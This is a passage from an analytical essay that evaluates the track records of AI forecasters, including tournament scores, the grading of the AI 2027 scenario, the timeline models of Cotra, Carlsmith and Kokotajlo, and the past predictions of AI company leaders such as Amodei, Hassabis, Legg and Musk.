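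People's stated uncertainty about revenue was also too narrow. Some respondents gave a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges were well calibrated on SWE-bench Verified, where 87% contained the answer, but on revenue only 58% did.

Forecasters had mixed results when AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. The median was only 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but AI Digest also resolved that question as yes. It had earlier expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they were probably right. But a model could also meet the threshold by giving substantial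 help to people with only basic training, and respondents were wrong to expect that models wouldn't.

Several people who had placed highly in earlier rankings did well. Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, a well-known competitive forecaster, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of the 413 people on the leaderboard, three of the project's staff ranked 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Larsen) and 41st (Kokotajlo). Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he had answered before o3, and he ranked eighth among the 138 people who had also done so. Lifland took part anonymously because he had chosen the scoring method and was deciding how questions resolved.

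Cotra's third place supports Lifland's decision to put her at the top of his list, though it rests on only about ten questions. She says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion. She still finished near the top partly because so many others missed revenue by as much.

Wildeford also came first of 2,975 people in a general forecasting contest that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. His AI result therefore suggests that a top generalist forecaster can compete with a crowd that follows AI closely. But he follows AI closely too, so his result is little evidence of how well superforecasters who don't would do.

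AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026. Entries closed on 25 January, and there are no scores yet because the questions are about where things stand on 31 December. Cotra published separate forecasts that January and reviewed ten of them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Five were about tasks she had thought AI was about 80% likely to be able to do by the end of the year, and five were about harder tasks she had put at about 20%.

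AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. Several AI systems had got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, and she judged that a forecast that AI would not produce a paper publishable in a top journal had failed "in spirit", if not on a strict reading. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. The two AI models that helped her with the grading disagreed about whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

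### Todd's review of the last 18 months

Todd's October 2026 review covers more kinds of forecaster than either contest. He compared three sets of forecasts with what had happened since: an article he wrote in March 2025, the forecasts he made after joining an expert panel that August, and other groups' published forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

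He was an optimist, but he still underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, more than most of the panel expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

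AI companies' revenue again exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, which was written to depict unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

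Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace between the old and new ones. Second, he misread benchmark scores. If a score is growing exponentially, the same amount of progress that takes it from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, but someone who reads the early rise as two points will expect only 12%.

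The ranking of the groups also depends on which experts are counted. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. The researchers' median was off by about 28 years, so the finding that AI experts did better than superforecasters doesn't hold for everyone who publishes on AI.

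Todd's comparison is informal. He didn't compute a Brier score for each group, and the groups didn't all answer the same questions. Its timing also biases it toward finding underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out too low in July but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. In October, for example, Todd could say only that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 might prove too optimistic. Cotra's August grading has the same bias, although the misses on FrontierMath and the Millennium problem are much too big for early grading to explain.

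### How much one fast period can prove

A more basic worry is that these contests reward whoever habitually guesses high. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to "AI will beat the trend" on every question, and another always says 50%. The second gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The first gets 0.04 in a fast period, when AI beats the trend every time, and 0.64 in a slow period, when it never does. If fast and slow periods are equally common, the first forecaster averages 0.34, which is worse than 0.25, despite winning easily half of the time. Adding more questions within one period doesn't help, because they all come out the same way for the same reason.

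In at least one period, high guesses had no clear advantage. Open Philanthropy checked where outcomes fell within the forecast distributions from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress. If forecasters lean neither way, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and a statistical test detected no departure from that pattern over the whole tournament. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far off, with the outcome more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

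Questions on which optimistic forecasts did badly are the best way to tell skill from a habit of optimism, and the AI 2025 survey had a few. Vollmer's worst result relative to other people was on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's was on RE-Bench, each time because they expected too much progress. But the AI Futures Project's staff did particularly well on both Cybench, where AI moved faster than the median forecast, and public concern, where opinion moved more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who guessed high on every question would have done badly on public concern. Believing in an early AGI doesn't explain the high scores on the benchmarks either, since people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them sooner, and slightly better if anything.

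*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost any other forecast, and it overshot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to roughly 75%. So a forecast could be too high even in these years, but only if it was very high.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021, in Steinhardt's second year, in the XPT, and again in the forecasts Todd reviewed. Because they kept guessing low after seeing earlier results, the case against them is stronger than if they had missed a single fast period. They may have begun to correct this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. In it, superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical medians of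 3.5 and 3.4 hours for the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. By Todd's account, AI had reached three hours that same month, so both forecasts were already close to out of date.

The scores so far justify preferring people who follow AI closely on questions about how soon AI will beat a benchmark or how much money AI companies will make. On other questions, the ranking of sources is much less certain. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A reader whose only rule was to guess higher than the superforecasters would have got those questions wrong.

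### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

These scores may not help readers choose between estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, the question that prompted Lifland's ranking. The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy scores would help with such questions, so they divided the participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various disasters by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

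Participants with good short-run scores included worriers and sceptics in about the same mix as those with poor scores, so weighting participants by these scores would hardly change the tournament's combined estimate of the danger. A reader therefore can't conclude that extinction is unlikely because superforecasters are accurate and gave it low estimates, or that the experts' higher estimates are better because experts beat superforecasters on MATH.

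However, the institute compared people's accuracy on short-run questions with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet check those beliefs against what happens. Skill at short-run questions might still help with long-run ones. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, so someone could have scored well by understanding hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A test restricted to AI questions might find a link that this one missed, but only a handful of them have resolved, so it would have little statistical power.

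The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91).

Until then, the scores are useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe mainly because they test the reasons behind them. Some participants may have put the risk low because they thought AI would stay weak for decades. The results on MATH and the Olympiad are direct evidence against that reason, but not against the view that powerful AI would come soon and people would be able to control it.

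## Individuals who have studied AI forecasting for years

Lifland ranked Cotra and Carlsmith first, and they have spent years on questions that most forecasters answer within hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, now belong in the same group. The main argument for trusting these forecasters is that they publish their reasoning, so anyone who disagrees can look for the error.

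### Models that others can check

Cotra's 2020 report forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train one and how quickly AI developers were getting access to more. She estimated the amount needed by averaging several guesses drawn from biology, such as that an AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. Her estimate of the supply combined growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, which let developers do more with the same hardware. For example, if AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, developers would reach that amount in 30 years with supply growing 2.5-fold a year, or in 20 years with fourfold growth.

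Cotra's median was about 2052. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that most of her premises had held up but judged the date about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on newer forecasts rather than actual outcomes, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, had helped write AI 2027. Still, other people could fix the model because Cotra had published all of it. Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. John Crox later checked Davidson's inputs against five years of newer data.

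Carlsmith's 2021 report did something similar for danger. He split an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The first number, for example, is the chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world. The third is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. A reader who disagrees only with that number can raise it from 40% to 80% and get a final estimate of 10%.

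In August 2026 Kokotajlo reduced the arrival of an "automated coder" to three numbers. The term means AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. He guessed that AI was making those engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

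5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would have given November 2027. As the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, Kokotajlo used five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought that growth was slower. Their opinion therefore accounts for about six months of his answer, and readers can see exactly where it came in.

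A published model isn't always the source of the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the AI 2027 timelines model late, when changing the dates would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the model mostly explained their reasoning and did little to set the dates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

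### How their forecasts have moved

| Forecaster | Forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Median date for transformative AI | about 2052 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |
| Carlsmith | Chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5% (2021) | over 10% (2022) |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for an automated coder | late 2029 (January 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Median date for an automated coder | early 2032 (January 2026) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
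| Greenblatt | Chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | about 15% (early 2026) | just under 30% (April 2026) |

Every row shows a shift towards earlier dates or greater danger, but the table leaves out 2025, when several of these people moved the other way. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in November. Greenblatt had thought that AI might be completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. It wasn't, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. That November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's forecast around a 6% chance of coming true.

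The April 2026 revisions came with reasons of uneven quality. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new measurements from METR led Kokotajlo and Lifland to cut their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His impression of one model is much harder to assess than METR's measurements, which anyone can check.

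A bigger change followed in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

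Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year, but she called this a naive extrapolation and did not offer it as her median.

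Mowshowitz thought these people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

There are grounds for that worry. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times, which would have shocked the forecasters much less. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.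 Both findings could be correct, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and everyday work is messier.

Lifland and colleagues also had to get a new date from a model whose predictions had just been far off. One of their methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's August simulations had shown an effect as large as METR's estimate, so the new date depends on settings that he had recently considered unlikely. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

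### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025, is the most detailed test of their forecasting because it gives specific numbers and dates. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 themselves.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
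| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark miss is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when they made the prediction. They expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5.

They had fixed the predictions in advance but not the rules for grading them. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. The mean was 75% of the scenario's pace and the median was 84%. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, they preferred to average by category, which gave a lower range of 58 to 66%. The grade for one prediction depended on which version of the forecast was used. METR's measurements were at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's April 2025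 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 they regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of its pace. They left out the older predictions this time, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from the changed list. The least accurate numerical prediction was of how much the public would worry about AI. They also marked as wrong the prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

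*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's more favorable assessment, found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

These percentages are useful for stretching the scenario's timetable. The scenario has AI begin to take over its own development at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take about 32 months, until the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028. The percentages are not accuracy scores like Brier scores, because a single storyline doesn't give each event a probability.

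By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In the August grading, a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up work on AI software, had been among the furthest behind. This was partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Whether a forecast looks slow or fast can therefore depend on an estimate that its authors revise.

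### Hands-on experience as a fourth criterion

Cotra's deference to engineers such as Greenblatt suggests that Lifland's three criteria leave out regular use of the newest AI systems in one's own work. Cotra had the judgment and the years of study, but she was not using the systems this way at the time. A professor of machine learning with decades of expertise may also never have given an AI a week's work and checked the result.

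Greenblatt's work in early 2026 shows what such experience can add. He wrote software to direct teams of AI agents and gave them two programming projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard problem in AI research, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. He concluded that AI was far better at software that is easy to check than METR's standard tests suggested, which was one reason he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028.

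It didn't prepare him for METR's later finding, partly because he was using public models. METR saw results from three models that Anthropic had not released, all better than any the public had used. In April, the AI Futures Project had noted that some AI company researchers its staff respected expected automated research sooner than its own forecasters did, but it gave those views only a little weight. If experience with the newest systems matters most, those views probably deserved more weight, although the researchers also have an interest in their employers' success.

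### Selection, fame and noise

People who worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in forecasting it, which should push specialists as a group towards early dates and high risks. On dates, however, their largest known error in 2026 was expecting too little progress, and in 2025 some of them moved their dates later when progress was slower than they expected.

Their estimates of danger have had no such test. Someone who studies the risk for a year and decides it is negligible will probably move on to another subject, while those who find it alarming stay and write more reports. Reading more of those reports can't correct for this, but finding people who studied the question at length and remained unconvinced can help, such as the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration.

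Another selection effect is that forecasters can become well known through luck. Kokotajlo became well known partly for a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, much of which has held up. If 200 people had each written a scenario with a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about ten would look prescient now, and few people would remember the other 190. Kokotajlo's later forecast, AI 2027, is a fairer test because he was already well known when it appeared, and it did reasonably well.

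In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people gave too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates because they remembered his successes but not his failed predictions. Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Later he was very confident that a small group would make a sudden leap to powerful AI without much computing power.

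The main reply was that Garfinkel had selected predictions that failed. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the earliest ones, which he had since disowned, and a complete list would include taking advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. This selection makes the list a weaker basis for estimating how often Yudkowsky is right. But Garfinkel's reason for caution remains, since people who trusted Yudkowsky's confidence in 2001 would have been badly misled.

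Supporters have also credited him with a successful forecast because Metaculus users moved their AGI date from 2052 to 2035 after he had said AGI would probably come well before 2050. He had never published a full probability distribution, so no one can say how much credit he deserves.

Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano is easier to score. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did so in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, that doubles the odds that he is the better guide to such questions, though it is only one result. If AI had fallen short, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84).

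Even an unbiased specialist's estimate is noisy. Carlsmith's six-step calculation shows how his estimate could range from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood. Lowering each of the first five probabilities by a fifth reduces the total from 5% to 1.7%, and raising each by a fifth increases it to about 13%. Greenblatt likewise called his own guesses unstable. His change from 15% to just under 30% is proportionally smaller than Carlsmith's swings, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether he had learned anything, though his written reasons are better evidence that he had.

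These forecasters also give very wide ranges. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Most of that width comes from the possibility that current methods stall, in which case almost any later date is possible. A 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 is still a strong claim, and it would matter to a government however late the 90th percentile was.

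### What to check before trusting one of them

A reader can start by looking for a list of the person's past forecasts that includes the misses, with dates showing that each forecast came before the outcome. If the forecasters graded their own forecasts, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, the reader can also check whether the list changed between gradings.

Some forecasts also come with conditions that a reader has to adjust for. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If it gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2028, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent that, the reader's own probability should be 45% (75% of 60%). The group has also forecast different milestones at different times, including a superhuman coder, an automated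 coder and a superhuman AI researcher, so a newer forecast with an earlier median date doesn't always mean that the group expects the same event sooner.

Then ask how much of the number is the person's own, since even Cotra and Kokotajlo defer partly to Greenblatt.

It's a bad sign if admirers keep citing one famous prediction and can't say how many others the person made, or if the person attacks other people's probabilities without publishing any. A willingness to name specific errors is a good sign. For example, Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that he had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but that it seemed to be around 20 times as long.

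## AI researchers and company leaders as individual forecasters

Lifland was least sure where to rank AI experts who have good judgment but have not spent long forecasting AI risk. Outside the small group of full-time forecasters, the most quoted experts run AI companies or do research at them. They rarely publish a forecasting model or a graded list of past forecasts, so readers have to piece together their track records from interviews.

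### What insiders can see

The head of an AI company sees new models months before the public does and knows how large the next training run will be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI, wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders could follow that rise in internal data as it happened, while outsiders had to guess.

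This advantage probably fades after a year or two, because nobody has yet trained the models that will matter by then. It also helps much more with forecasting what AI can do than with forecasting how people will use it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, predicted that radiologists would no longer be needed within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that hospitals did more scans because scans became cheaper, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who only read scans and never talked to patients. He was closer to right about the technology, since regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

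Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2028 but thought practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but that the growth and job losses they expected have not appeared.

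Company leaders have even less inside information about regulation or catastrophe. They may know how their own models behave in safety tests, but an AI takeover would also depend on rivals' models and how governments respond.

### What the dates refer to

The forecasters in this table are not all predicting the same event.

| Forecaster | Term | What it means | Most recent date |
|---|---|---|---|
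| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | An agent that can handle "the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI | A system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" show, plus physical skill | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Powerful AI | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and able to work alone for weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
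| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Digital superintelligence | "smarter than any human at anything" | Already here |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Human-level AI | He gave no definition with this forecast | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry | AGI | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade |

Legg's forecast may be later than Hassabis's for the same achievement, although his date looks earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that. His full AGI could develop new scientific theories, which is close to what Hassabis requires. Legg's timeline would put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, unless he has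 since moved that date too.

LeCun, usually counted among the sceptics, has given a timeline not far from Hassabis's recent one. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created*, LeCun said while at Meta that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. In January 2026 Hassabis was still saying five to ten years.

The clearest disagreement about dates is between Hassabis and Marcus, because Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, adopts Hassabis's definition. That definition requires an AI that could come up with general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as robots with human physical abilities.

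### Experts' dates before 2014

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which drew on a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Experts' timelines looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed.

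They also examined some famous cases. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. This was far too optimistic, even though the people who wrote it included some of the best-informed in the world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom many AI researchers dismissed, had a better sense of the limits of their methods. The three authors blamed the poor record of experts' predicted dates partly on a lack of feedback, since someone who predicts AI in 20 years must wait 20 years to find out whether they were right.

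This history was a good reason in 2014 to distrust experts' predicted dates for advances in AI, and it still counts against long-range predictions. But experts who forecast the next year or two now get the feedback that earlier experts lacked.

### Legg and Hassabis

Legg's date was typical of the pattern Armstrong and his colleagues found. In 2009, Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* recorded it as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of falling between 2018 and 2036. In 2011, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, then 17 years away. Someone who always expects AI in 17 years would now say 2043, but Legg kept the same year. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

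Inc. Russia reports that on 25 November 2026 he raised his probability of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) places this amid a series of scientific results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis five days earlier by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude. The change from 50% to 65% almost doubles the odds, from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. The revision is modest, perhaps because a proof that no human had found is weak evidence about whether AI can do what most people can.

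Legg's main forecast has not resolved, but some of his intermediate forecasts have, and they were too early. In 2009 he argued, in part, that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but the first officially recognised one appeared in 2022. In 2011 he expected a single system to have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years. DeepMind's Gato, which roughly fits that description except for hearing, also appeared in 2022.

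He has also changed what he is forecasting. In 2011 the question was about "human-level machine intelligence", and his current forecast is for minimal AGI, the lower of two levels he has since defined. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, he will deserve credit for a date he held when most people in the field thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all. He will deserve less if the 2011 question meant something closer to full AGI.

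Hassabis has changed his forecast much more. In January 2026 his range was 2031 to 2036, and by the middle of the year it was 2030 plus or minus one. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October his forecast was two to three years away. The middle of his range moved about five years earlier in nine months. In January he dismissed the mathematical problems AI was solving as far from true invention, and by October he was citing progress in AI agents. That progress justifies some revision, but it does not show that AI is close to producing a new theory of physics, which his definition requires.

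### Amodei on code and "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that companies used. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs* (2025) concluded that the forecast had not come true even at Anthropic. In a securities filing in October 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. The 90% forecast had therefore come true at one unusually enthusiastic company 18 months after Amodei made it.

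When AI did come to write 90% of the code, this meant a smaller gain in productivity than it had seemed to. Suppose a team still writes the 10,000 lines of code it used to, and AI now adds 90,000 more. If each AI line is worth a tenth as much as one of the team's, AI writes 90% of the code but the total value is only 1.9 times what it was. Redwood Research likewise guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. METR (2026) lists other reasons why the amount of code may exaggerate the gain, including that AI code may be wordier and that people may use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before.

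Amodei's larger forecast is that "powerful AI" will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He describes it as running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 6% and proposed that the forecast has clearly failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, or most remote office jobs.

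Anthropic published no milestones of its own, so Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen along the way. AI would need to make a leading company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. Kokotajlo's guess for August 2026 was twice as fast, which would put progress about five months behind this schedule. Progress in mathematics is well ahead of other areas. AI can already prove unsolved theorems, which is one of the abilities Amodei wrote that powerful AI would have.

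In 2023 Amodei said that something much like AGI could be two or three years away, and in 2025 he again said two to three years. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that progress had matched his expectations, give or take "a year or two", which is a large error for a forecast of two or three years.

### Musk and Marcus

In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor graded this mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". On 22 November 2026 he declared that it had arrived, without naming a model or giving evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Under Musk's definition, his claim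 is wrong if a person still beats AI at even one task.

Marcus has a mixed record too. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Taylor graded this correct. But Todd notes that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, of the leap that AI would make in mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

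AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes company leaders look much worse than Todd does. By August 2026 it had settled five famous forecasts. The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal was right, while those by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all failed. But the site chooses the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often leaders are right. It also scores each forecast only at its deadline, so it counts Amodei's forecast about code as a miss, although anyone who had planned for AI to write most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2026 would have been right.

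### Allowing for what a forecaster has to gain

Predicting early dates for AGI helps companies attract investors and recruits. The Swedish researcher Pontus Wärnestål says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that promising a product will have enormous future value raises the company's valuation. Early dates can also influence politicians. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

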